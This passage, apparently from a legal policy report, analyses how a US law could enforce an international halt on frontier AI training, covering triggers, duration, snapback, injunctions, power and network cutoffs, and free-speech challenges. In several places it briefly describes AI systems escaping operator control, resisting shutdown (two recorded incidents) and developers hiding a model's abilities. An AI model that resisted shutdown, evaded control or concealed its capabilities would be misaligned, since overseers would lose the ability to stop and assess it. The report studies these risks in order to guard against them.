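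*Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) shows that an official may be able to withhold the finding that triggers a law. American law required the commerce secretary to certify any country whose whaling reduced the effectiveness of the international whaling programme, and certification led to a cut in fishing rights. Japan was exceeding its quota for sperm whales, but the secretary declined to certify it after it agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the law left the secretary room to decide. A court could more easily order a secretary to certify a plain fact, such as the result of a vote.

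The Administrative Procedure Act covers cabinet secretaries but not the president, so companies could challenge a certificate more easily if a secretary signed it instead of the president. A secretary's refusal to certify would also be easier to challenge.

### If an international body decides what American law requires

Suppose the parties can later vote to lower the threshold from 10^27 operations to 10^26. Congress could use a static reference, which adopts the terms that exist when the law passes, so the American limit would stay at 10^27 until Congress changed it. It could instead use a dynamic reference, which bans whatever the parties ban at any given time. That would keep American law consistent with the agreement, but foreign governments would then be helping to write American criminal law.

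The federal appeals court in Washington decided the main case, *NRDC v. EPA*, in 2006. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries had to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. The parties approved 8,942 tonnes for American use in 2005, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had violated the parties' decisions by allowing too much new production when companies held large stocks.

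The court ruled that those decisions were political commitments, not law that American judges could enforce. It reasoned that if they were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The court avoided that constitutional problem by reading the Clean Air Act as not adopting the decisions. It never held that Congress could not adopt them, and a halt law that expressly adopted the parties' future votes would force a court to decide whether Congress can.

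The government would have some useful precedents. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a law that applies a state's criminal law on federal land within that state, including crimes the state creates later. Appeals courts have also upheld the Lacey Act, which punishes Americans for trading in wildlife taken in violation of foreign law. But American voters elect state legislatures, and the Lacey Act mostly concerns trade with the country whose law was broken, so neither case is very similar to one in which a foreign vote shuts down an American business.

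Congress can avoid most of the risk by requiring an American official to act before an international decision binds a company. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out schedule if the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster one. The faster schedule binds companies only through the agency's regulation, which they can challenge in court. Section 5 of the UN Participation Act similarly lets the president choose which measures to apply after the Security Council acts, and the United States can veto the Council's decision.

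*Consumers' Research* supports, by analogy, letting an international body recommend a new threshold to the commerce secretary. In that case, the Court allowed a private company to calculate telephone charges because the Federal Communications Commission can revise the figures and has the final say. The secretary would likewise need real power to refuse a recommendation, so the United States might sometimes break the agreement.

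### Who may certify the trigger, and who may end the halt

The president and the cabinet secretaries may certify that a law's trigger has occurred, but Congress's staff may not if the certificate has legal effect. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts when the projected federal deficit was too large, and the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, determined their size. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck down the comptroller general's role, because Congress can remove him and so may not give him executive power. The law contained a fallback procedure in case of such a ruling, which would be a sensible precaution in a halt law too.

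In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court largely ruled out the alternative of an independent commission whose members might serve long terms and be hard for a president to dismiss. Such protection would make them less likely to certify a false vote or ignore a real one. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the causes the law required. The Court held, six to three, that the president must be able to dismiss such officials at will, because enforcing the law against private parties is executive power.

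A finding that puts a criminal ban into effect would probably also count as executive power. Congress could still create a commission, but a president who opposed the halt could dismiss its members before they certified anything. The Court usually strikes down only the protection against dismissal and leaves the rest of the law in force, so the ban would probably survive.

Two possible exceptions remain. The Court did not rule out protection for bodies that only investigate and inform, so independent experts could perhaps publish a report on the vote, which would at least be embarrassing to ignore, and leave the certificate to the secretary. The Court also left room for the Federal Reserve because of its history, which a new AI commission would lack. On the same day, it ruled that the administration should have let a dismissed Federal Reserve official argue her case, according to the National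 Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress also cannot reserve the power to end a halt by its own vote. The same ruling stopped it from cancelling national emergencies that way. Jagdish Chadha was a student who had overstayed his visa. The attorney general let him stay in the country, but the House of Representatives overruled the decision under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. The Supreme Court held that the House was legislating, so the measure had to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto.

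If Congress put such a veto in a halt law anyway, a court would probably strike the veto and keep the halt, as the Supreme Court did with the immigration law. The executive would then have more power than Congress meant to give it. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch called delegation a ratchet, because Congress has difficulty taking a power back when the president can veto the attempt. A sunset clause would avoid this problem.

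### Power over training inside one state

All of this assumes that Congress may regulate AI training, which its power over interstate commerce almost certainly allows. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing in aggregate could affect the national market. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips from out of state and usually produces a product sold nationwide. Even a model that a company kept for itself would affect the national AI market more than one patient's plants would affect the marijuana market.

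The treaty power offers a second basis. Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain to protect birds that crossed the Canadian border, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), reasoning that Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty.

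*Bond v. United States* (2014) showed more clearly the justices' doubts about Congress's power to carry out treaties. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. Prosecutors charged her under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The majority did not reconsider *Holland*, although Justices Scalia and Thomas argued that a treaty cannot enlarge Congress's powers. A halt law would state plainly that it covers AI training, and a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is hardly a local matter.

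Relying on the treaty power also raises a timing problem, because *Holland* concerned a treaty already in force and Congress might pass a dormant statute before any treaty takes effect. Congress would do better to rely on its commerce power and treat any later treaty as extra support.

### Later international decisions in German and EU law

German lawyers also distinguish static references, which raise few problems there, from dynamic ones. The Federal Constitutional Court allows dynamic references within limits, which are tighter for criminal law. In 2016 it struck down a criminal provision on beef labels because parliament had left a ministry to decide which breaches of EU rules would be crimes. But Germany's constitution lets parliament transfer powers to international organisations. Parliament's consent to a treaty also covers later decisions within the programme it approved, but not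 fundamental changes to that programme. A German halt law could therefore probably follow later votes more closely than an American one, if parliament defined the crime itself.

EU law is even more open to laws that depend on international decisions. The Court of Justice held in *Sevince* (1990) that individuals could rely in court on some decisions of a council set up under the EU's agreement with Turkey. EU wine law refers to recommendations from an international wine organisation that the EU has not joined. In 2014 the court ruled that ministers could set a common EU position before that organisation voted, because its recommendations would affect EU law. The EU's legislators must still settle the essential elements of a law themselves. For a halt, these would presumably include the ban and who has to obey it.

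### The designs in order of legal risk

For a US statute, the order is probably this:

1. **An American official certifies the event.** This is the safest, provided that Congress writes the ban and its threshold into the Act and a cabinet secretary or the president signs. The Supreme Court has upheld comparable laws for more than two centuries, and companies know when the ban starts.
2. **The Act names the event.** The nondelegation risk is even lower, but a disputed vote could leave companies unsure whether training is a crime. The risk is small if the event has an official record that nobody contests.
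3. **An international body decides and American law follows.** If an American official must first adopt each decision and may refuse, the risk is moderate. If later decisions bind companies automatically, a court might well strike down that part of the law, and *NRDC v. EPA* would be the first case the company cited.

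## How to write the trigger, duration and termination clauses

An official's certificate is probably the easiest trigger to defend in an American court, but the drafters still have to decide what the official certifies, how long the order lasts and what ends it. Existing AI laws offer little help. Perez found no instrument that specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart, or on what evidence. He notes that the AI Kill Switch Act would set no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for lifting it.

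### Choosing a trigger

A halt law could take effect on notice from the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official text and informs the parties of votes and withdrawals. It could instead require an American official to certify the vote. The trigger could also be a technical finding, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of capability or an AI incident causing a stated amount of damage. Under a reciprocity trigger, the law would take effect once other states with a stated share of the world's frontier compute had issued their own halt orders.

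| Trigger | False activation | Deadlock | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositary's notice | Rare, unless someone forges the notice or miscounts the vote | Possible if governments dispute the vote | Governments can pressure the depositary or trade votes |
| Official's certificate | Rare if the official checks the facts | Likely if the president opposes the halt | Companies and the White House can lean on the official |
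| Technical finding | Fairly likely, because tests are imprecise | Likely, because experts disagree | A developer can hide a model's abilities, or a rival can stage an incident |
| Reciprocity | Rare | Very likely, because each state can wait for the others | States can misreport their compute |

A depositary's notice is quick and public, but a depositary mostly records what governments tell it and cannot settle their disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Finke notes that many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. If governments disagreed in the same way about whether they had activated a halt, a company would be in a bad position.

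Some proposals would make a technical finding the trigger for a pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that states pause a model's development if their AI safety institutes find that it poses an unacceptable risk. But such findings are uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to Perez, the company paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules but continued developing it. A law that required proof of the dangerous capability would not have applied to Astra, while one that applied whenever nobody could rule the capability out might soon cover every new model.

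Incidents are nearly as hard to classify. Perez had two language models sort 1,400 recorded AI incidents under the same written rules. For the incidents he kept, the models agreed only about 80 percent of the time on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Lawyers for a company and a government would probably agree less often. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for. Technical findings therefore seem better as evidence for governments deciding how to vote than as the legal trigger in each country.

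### The trouble with waiting for others

Reciprocity appeals to people who fear that the United States would stop alone, but it can give one country a veto. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States, with about 36 percent, refused to join in 2001. Without Russia, the remaining countries had only 47 percent, so the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

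Frontier compute is more concentrated than emissions were. Suppose the United States has 70 percent of it, China 16 percent and everyone else 14 percent. If American law required orders covering half the compute outside the United States, China alone could block the halt, because it would have 16 of the remaining 30 percentage points.

If the American order takes effect only once the Chinese order is in force, and the Chinese order only once the American one is, neither will ever start. Drafters can avoid this by making reciprocity a condition for continuing the halt rather than starting it. The American order would begin after the vote and lapse two weeks later unless enough other governments had issued theirs, so American companies would risk losing two weeks.

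The best trigger probably combines the depositary's notice with certification by the secretary of state. The secretary would have 48 hours after the notice to either certify it or publish reasons for rejecting it. If the secretary did neither, the notice itself would count as the certificate. If the secretary rejected the notice, a judge could examine the published reasons.

### Defining what the order forbids

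*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with unusually careful definitions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, far below the 10^27 in the Texas example, and require international approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

The draft treaty's definitions close several loopholes. A developer might train a model to just below the limit, declare it finished and then train it further, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training. That limit also covers every model built before the treaty. Chips can also do more operations per second at lower precision, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. A domestic statute could deal with further training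 more simply by counting all the computation that went into a model, including the computation used for the earlier models it was built from.

A compute limit does not cover research that makes training more efficient, so Scher and colleagues would also ban certain AI research and let larger training runs use only approved techniques. They would allow exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The research ban would be much harder to write into an American criminal statute. A phrase such as "activities that materially advance toward" superintelligence gives an engineer little idea of what is illegal, and a ban that reached published papers would meet free speech objections. Congress could more easily forbid a specific use of computers, such as running AI agents on AI research with more than a stated number of chips.

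### Keeping the limit up to date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a halt, a capability that required 10^27 operations at the start would require about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and about 4 × 10^24 after five. Efficiency might improve more slowly if developers could not run large experiments.

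Most proposals would have an international body update the compute limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have governments review the limit in Geneva at least once a year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest basing updates on tests, so that the limit falls whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less computation. Capability tests are better suited to updating the limit than to triggering a halt, because a mistaken result would only shift the limit somewhat.

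Congress could avoid much of the legal risk of following a foreign body's changes to the limit by writing a schedule of cuts into the Act. The limit might fall by two thirds each year unless the commerce secretary finds that a smaller cut would be enough.

### What happens when Congress does nothing

A halt order's duration can follow one of three rules. Under automatic expiry, the order ends on a fixed date unless Congress passes a new law to continue it. A renewal clause also sets an end date but guarantees a vote on extending the order, usually with limits on debate so that a minority of senators cannot block the vote. Under a disapproval rule, the order continues until Congress votes to end it. The president can veto Congress's decision under all three.

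The rules matter most when the House, the Senate and the president disagree:

| Who wants the halt to continue | Automatic expiry | Guaranteed renewal vote | Disapproval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers and the president | Continues if a new law passes in time | Continues | Continues |
| One chamber only | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| The president only | Ends | Ends | Continues, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto |
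| Both chambers, but not the president | Ends, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto | Ends, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto | Continues, unless the president can revoke the order alone |

In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add one to a larger bill. But the Senate then rejected that bill, the House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September.

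The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had the opposite default. Under a law Congress had passed, the agreement would go ahead unless Congress disapproved it within 60 days. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving it. In the Senate, 58 of the 100 senators voted to bring a disapproval resolution to a final vote, two short of the number needed. The agreement therefore went ahead, although most members of both chambers opposed it.

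Treaties also have a default outcome if governments cannot agree on what to do next. Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it, so a government that wanted to resume training could refuse to extend it. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration that only the Executive Council can amend, by consensus, so either China or the United States could prevent a general relaxation of the limits.

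Finke points out that a fixed end date also lets developers who expect the agreement to end spend the last months preparing to train again, and lets everyone with an interest in the outcome plan when to lobby. But a halt with no end date would confirm the fear that emergency powers never go away.

Perez suggests that emergency orders should expire after a short period unless officials renew them "on a fresh showing of necessity". That seems the best basis for a halt too, if the law also has a sunset clause after several years. A divided Congress could then neither end the halt in its second month by failing to act nor let it run for decades. People who distrust the power would want an earlier sunset date.

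### When a partner leaves or cheats

Finke examined the exit clauses of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. The clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early, and none sets out when the underlying problem would count as solved.

Drafters first need to decide whether one country's departure ends the halt for the others. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, one party's notice ended the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later. But when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other parties remained bound. An AI halt could survive the loss of a country with few chips, but probably not the loss of China or the United States. A domestic law should therefore end the halt when the remaining partners hold too little compute for it to work, rather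 than whenever a country leaves.

Proposals for the notice period for withdrawal differ widely. Finke suggests four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, and would require a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. The United States and China seem unlikely to do so.

A halt agreement needs a workable way to decide whether a party has violated it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then find a violation and respond, for example by calling for sanctions. But the council acts only by consensus, so if China accused the United States of cheating, the United States could block the finding. The draft does let states take protective action without waiting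 for the council, including cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, but it is dangerous to rely on such action in place of a working procedure.

### Snapback

The UN Security Council dealt with a similar veto problem in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 agreement with Iran and provided for lifting UN sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed any later attempt to reimpose the sanctions, so the resolution reversed the default. If a participant in the agreement complained of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions off. Otherwise they returned automatically, through what diplomats called the snapback. A single permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing that resolution.

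The snapback clause for UN sanctions on Iran worked formally but caused two serious disputes. In August 2020 the United States invoked the clause, although it had left the nuclear agreement in 2018. Nearly all the other Security Council members said it was no longer a participant, and they ignored the sanctions it claimed had returned. France, Germany and Britain invoked the clause in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions off won only four of the fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, about three weeks before the clause was due to expire. Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force.

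An AI agreement could use a snapback either to end the halt or to restore limits that the parties had relaxed. If one complaint released every party from the halt unless they voted to continue it, any government that wanted to train again would only have to complain. The second use would be safer. One complaint would restore the earlier limit unless the parties voted to keep the looser one, so companies would lose some training time if the complaint was unfounded, but the halt would not end.

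The clause should also specify whether a government that has left or broken the agreement may still complain. Domestic law needs its own way to settle a dispute like the one in 2025, because a company must know which limit applies. The simplest way is probably to make the secretary of state's published certificate decisive for American companies until a court sets it aside.

### Deciding that training is safe again

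Most supporters of a halt want it to end when AI development has become safe enough, which is hard to define in law. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including that the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving problems over several years. That condition is closely tied to safety, but two governments could argue for years about whether the field had met it. Finke finds the same tension more generally. He rates a fixed date as easy to verify but a poor guide to the danger, and progress in safety research as a much better guide but harder to verify.

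Precise tests can mislead as well. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that ended the halt after 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks would have ended it too soon. Companies would also design their systems to pass whatever test the treaty named.

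Because any safety finding may be wrong, governments should probably lift the halt in stages. Finke envisages raising the compute limit in steps. After a first finding, governments might allow runs three times larger for six months, test the resulting models, and then decide on the next increase. The snapback would remain available throughout. Officials improvised the staged return of Anthropic's models after the June 2026 order. A halt law should name who approves each stage and require them to publish their reasons.

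### A calendar with a gap

Even well-drafted national laws can let a halt lapse in one country while it remains in force in another. Suppose the United States and one partner both act two days after the parties vote for a halt. The American order lasts 60 days, but the partner relies on emergency regulations that lapse after 30, as Britain's do.

| Day | United States | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The depositary's notice arrives; training continues | The notice arrives; training continues |
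| 2 | The secretary of state certifies the notice, and a 60-day order begins | Ministers make 30-day regulations |
| 32 | The order remains in force | The regulations lapse, and training may resume |
| 62 | The order lapses unless officials renew it | No order has been in force for 30 days |

A 30-day gap is long enough for a cluster sustaining 4 × 10^20 operations per second to complete an entire run of 10^27 operations. The cluster would need roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips, each working at 40 percent of capacity, so only the very largest sites could do it. But a company that had saved a half-finished run on day 2 would need only half as many chips to finish it in the same time.

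If the American order depended on reciprocity, the partner's lapse might also end it on day 32, which would give every other government a reason to let its companies resume.

The partner could solve this by renewing early. Its ministers could make a second set of regulations on day 27 and a third on day 52, which would cover the period until day 82. This works under existing law, but the partner's parliament would have to approve each set, and one lost vote would reopen the gap.

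Alternatively, the partner could use its first 30 days to pass a dedicated statute. Its law and the American one would then end on the same date, set in the agreement, so neither country would have to stop for longer than the other. This works better for a long halt, but it depends on the partner's parliament passing the statute in time.

### A short set of clauses

The following clauses for an American statute are the author's own illustration and come from no bill or treaty.

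1. *Prohibition.* While a halt order is in force, no person may conduct a training run that raises the total computation used to produce a model above the limit, or knowingly supply computing power for one. The total includes the computation used for any earlier model from which the model derives.
2. *Limit.* The limit is 10^27 operations. It falls by two thirds on each anniversary of the order, unless the Secretary of Commerce publishes a finding that a smaller reduction will prevent an increase in capability.
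3. *Trigger.* Within 48 hours of receiving the depositary's notice that the parties have activated a halt, the Secretary of State shall certify the notice or publish a finding that it is false or that the vote was invalid. If the Secretary does neither, the notice has the effect of a certificate. A halt order takes effect on certification.
4. *Reciprocity.* The order ends after 14 days unless states with at least half of the frontier compute outside the United States have issued equivalent orders. If their share later falls below half, the order ends 21 days after the fall, unless the share has recovered.
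5. *Duration.* The order lasts 60 days. The Secretary of State may renew it for 60 days at a time on published evidence that the agreement remains in force and that the states counted under clause 4 are complying. No halt may last more than five years without a new Act of Congress.
6. *Resumption.* If the parties raise their limit, the Secretary of Commerce may raise the limit in clause 2 to no more than the same figure. If the parties' earlier limit returns, the Secretary of State shall certify this within 48 hours, and the limit in clause 2 then returns as well.

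Clause 6 lets an international decision restore a limit, but only one that Congress has already written into the Act.

### Testing the clauses

Suppose someone breaks into the depositary's computers and sends a false notice on a Saturday morning. The secretary of state has until Monday to telephone other governments and reject it. If the secretary is fooled, the order takes effect, but it ends after 14 days because no other government issues one, and companies lose two weeks of training. The weak point is the rule that silence counts as a certificate, because a false notice could take effect while the secretary was ill or travelling. The statute should name a deputy who must act when the secretary can't.

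If governments voted for a halt because they mistook a computer outage for an AI attack, the notice would still be true and the secretary would have to certify it. The 60-day expiry is the only clause that would limit the damage.

If the secretary certifies a notice on 3 July, the order lasts until 1 September, when Congress is usually still in its summer recess. If the law required Congress to vote on renewal, members would have to vote in July, less than a month into the halt, or return early. The draft avoids this by having the secretary renew the order. British law instead requires Parliament to return within days if ministers make emergency regulations during a recess. That gives legislators more control, and Congress could copy it if members did not trust the secretary.

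The 21-day wait in clause 4 makes sense for a partner whose regulations have lapsed by accident, but it is far too long for one that has deliberately left. If China held 16 of the 30 points of compute outside the United States and openly resumed training, the share of foreign compute covered by equivalent orders would fall to 47 percent, but American companies would have to wait another 21 days. In that time the very large cluster from the calendar example could perform more than 7 × 10^26 operations, nearly three quarters of a forbidden run. The clause should let the secretary of state end the order at once if a government announces that it is resuming training, or if the secretary publishes proof that it has.

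Secret defection is harder to handle. Clause 5 requires evidence that partners are complying, so a secretary who has none cannot renew the order, and the halt ends within 60 days. This protects American companies but makes the halt depend on inspectors getting into foreign data centres quickly. The clause also gives a president who wants to resume training an easy way out, unless Congress changes its "may" to "shall". Even then, judges would be reluctant to overrule a secretary who said that secret intelligence showed a partner was cheating.

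## What happens after a halt order: compliance, lawsuits and compensation

Suppose the secretary of state certifies the vote and the company in Texas gets its halt order that evening. The company would probably obey, because few executives would risk prison for one model. But it might keep training while it sued, or start a new run that its lawyers thought the order did not cover, and officials would then have to force it to stop.

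### Asking a judge

If a company refused to obey a halt order, the government would usually ask a federal judge for an injunction, which might take a few days in an urgent case. An injunction binds the company and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey, so its cloud provider would have to cut off the training run too. If the company still refused, the judge could fine it for every day of delay and jail its executives until they complied.

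Compliance depends heavily on how the order is worded. Perez describes how Apple responded when a court ordered it to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, limited where the links could appear and added a warning screen. A judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025, and an appeals court agreed but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for conduct that violates an injunction's "spirit" but is not mentioned in its text. If the Court decides it cannot, an AI developer could exploit any gap in the wording, for example by training several smaller models and merging them, until a judge rewrote the injunction.

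Officials also have to check that the company has obeyed. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them because, as Perez points out, outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model is gone. Inspectors on site could see that a training run had ended, but they could not easily confirm that all copies of its last checkpoint were gone.

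### Cutting off the electricity

Could officials simply cut the power? Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study, asked whether US authorities could use electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They arranged the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end:

1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem.
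2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from networks and cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials compel internet companies to disconnect the site.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts off the electricity.

Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". Officials might not know where the system was running, and their legal authority would be uncertain. Data centres can also run on backup power, as they did in two recent events after losing their grid connection.

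The study covers models in use, which need far less computing power than training does, so the sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. A frontier training site is much easier to locate, and its electric utility knows the address. Officials would also have more time, because a training run takes weeks. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power would probably fail against a system that could quickly restart on other computers, but a frontier training run needs a huge cluster, and few other sites could host it.

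A training site could have less backup power than other data centers, or much more. An operator might install fewer generators because a training run can resume from a checkpoint after an outage. But some developers generate electricity on site, as xAI has done with gas turbines in Memphis, so officials might have to cut off the gas as well as grid power.

### The Federal Power Act

The main federal emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935. It lets the energy secretary order temporary changes in how electricity is generated, delivered or transmitted if, for example, demand rises suddenly or supply runs short. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary can do this "with or without notice, hearing, or report". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) says the secretary has discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the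 power system operates. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the section to organisations that own or operate power plants or lines, so officials would probably address an order to the utility.

Officials have already applied the section to data centres, but to keep them running. Before a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators, according to Fortune (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reports similar orders during the summer's heat waves. A data centre that obeyed would stop drawing power from the grid and could carry on training.

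The D.C. Circuit has since narrowed the section. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its planned closure. The plant's owner had spent years arranging replacement power, with the approval of state regulators and the regional grid operator, according to the court's opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The judges cancelled the order on 11 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that they limited the section to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response". Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, quotes their warning that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions".

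Officials might lawfully disconnect a huge data centre for a few hours in a heat wave, but they could hardly use the same authority to enforce a halt for years, because a dangerous model is not a grid-reliability risk. Texas has a similar limit. A 2025 state law requires large new electricity users to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during a severe shortage. The equipment would work just as well in a halt, but the law does not allow that use.

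### Closing the network

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close some communications facilities, but its text in the U.S. Code gives the president much less power over AI than JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) suggests. The article presents the section as a sweeping power for wartime or a national emergency.

In a national emergency, the president may close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The devices must be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was worried in 1951 about signals that could guide an enemy. A lawyer might try to apply this power to a data centre because computer chips emit a little radiation at the listed frequencies, but the equipment would also have to meet the navigational requirement.

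The president may close facilities for wire communication, which might include a data centre's internet connection, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. An agreement among governments to stop training is nearly the opposite of such a threat. A company that disobeys the order usually faces a maximum fine of only $5,000. Even a lawful disconnection might not end a training run whose chips and data were all in one building, though it would interrupt one spread across several sites.

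### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

According to Perez, officials also lack the authority to stop many other uses of AI. He studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his classification rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400, and he resolved their disagreements under a procedure he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

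In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

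Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The pattern reversed for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases.

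A training run looks more like the 506 cases, although the comparison is loose, since the database covers systems already in use.

The figure of 506 is also uncertain. The two models agreed only about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez had no measure of their agreement on whether the gap was legal or technical. He used a fixed rule to class harmful content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Many of these cases would count as technical gaps if the main problem were instead that platforms cannot reliably filter such content. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five. The database also probably misses many harms that people quietly prevented, so the 80 percent may overstate how rarely anyone stops a harmful system.

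Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. More capable systems may resist more often, and companies are preparing for that. Scribner reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These procedures would help a company comply with a halt order, but officials would still need the legal power to issue one.

### How soon a court could suspend the order

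A company that sues would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which would suspend the halt order, usually for up to two weeks, until the judge can hear arguments for a longer suspension. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair, and what the public interest requires.

The time courts take to rule on emergency orders varies a great deal. President Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and a judge blocked the seizure on 29 April. An appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day. In the Campbell coal plant case, POWER dates the first order to 23 May 2025. The department kept renewing it, so the policy had lasted more than fifteen months when the court ruled.

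A suspension might also help only one company. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that district judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to protect the people who sued. The first AI company to win could therefore resume training while its rivals remained barred from it. Those rivals would presumably sue within days.

Congress could send every challenge to a halt order to one court and forbid judges from suspending the order while a challenge is pending. It did this for price controls in the Second World War, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Judges might be less willing to accept such limits in peacetime.

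### Whether training is protected speech

The company would probably argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with it, but not the model's weights. The amendment does not protect hardware. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but he and Mark are frank about the legal risks of some restrictions.

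The main precedent on software is *Bernstein v. United States*, from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A district judge held that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed but did not extend its ruling to object code, which instructs a machine. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Model weights resemble object code more than source code, since people cannot read them.

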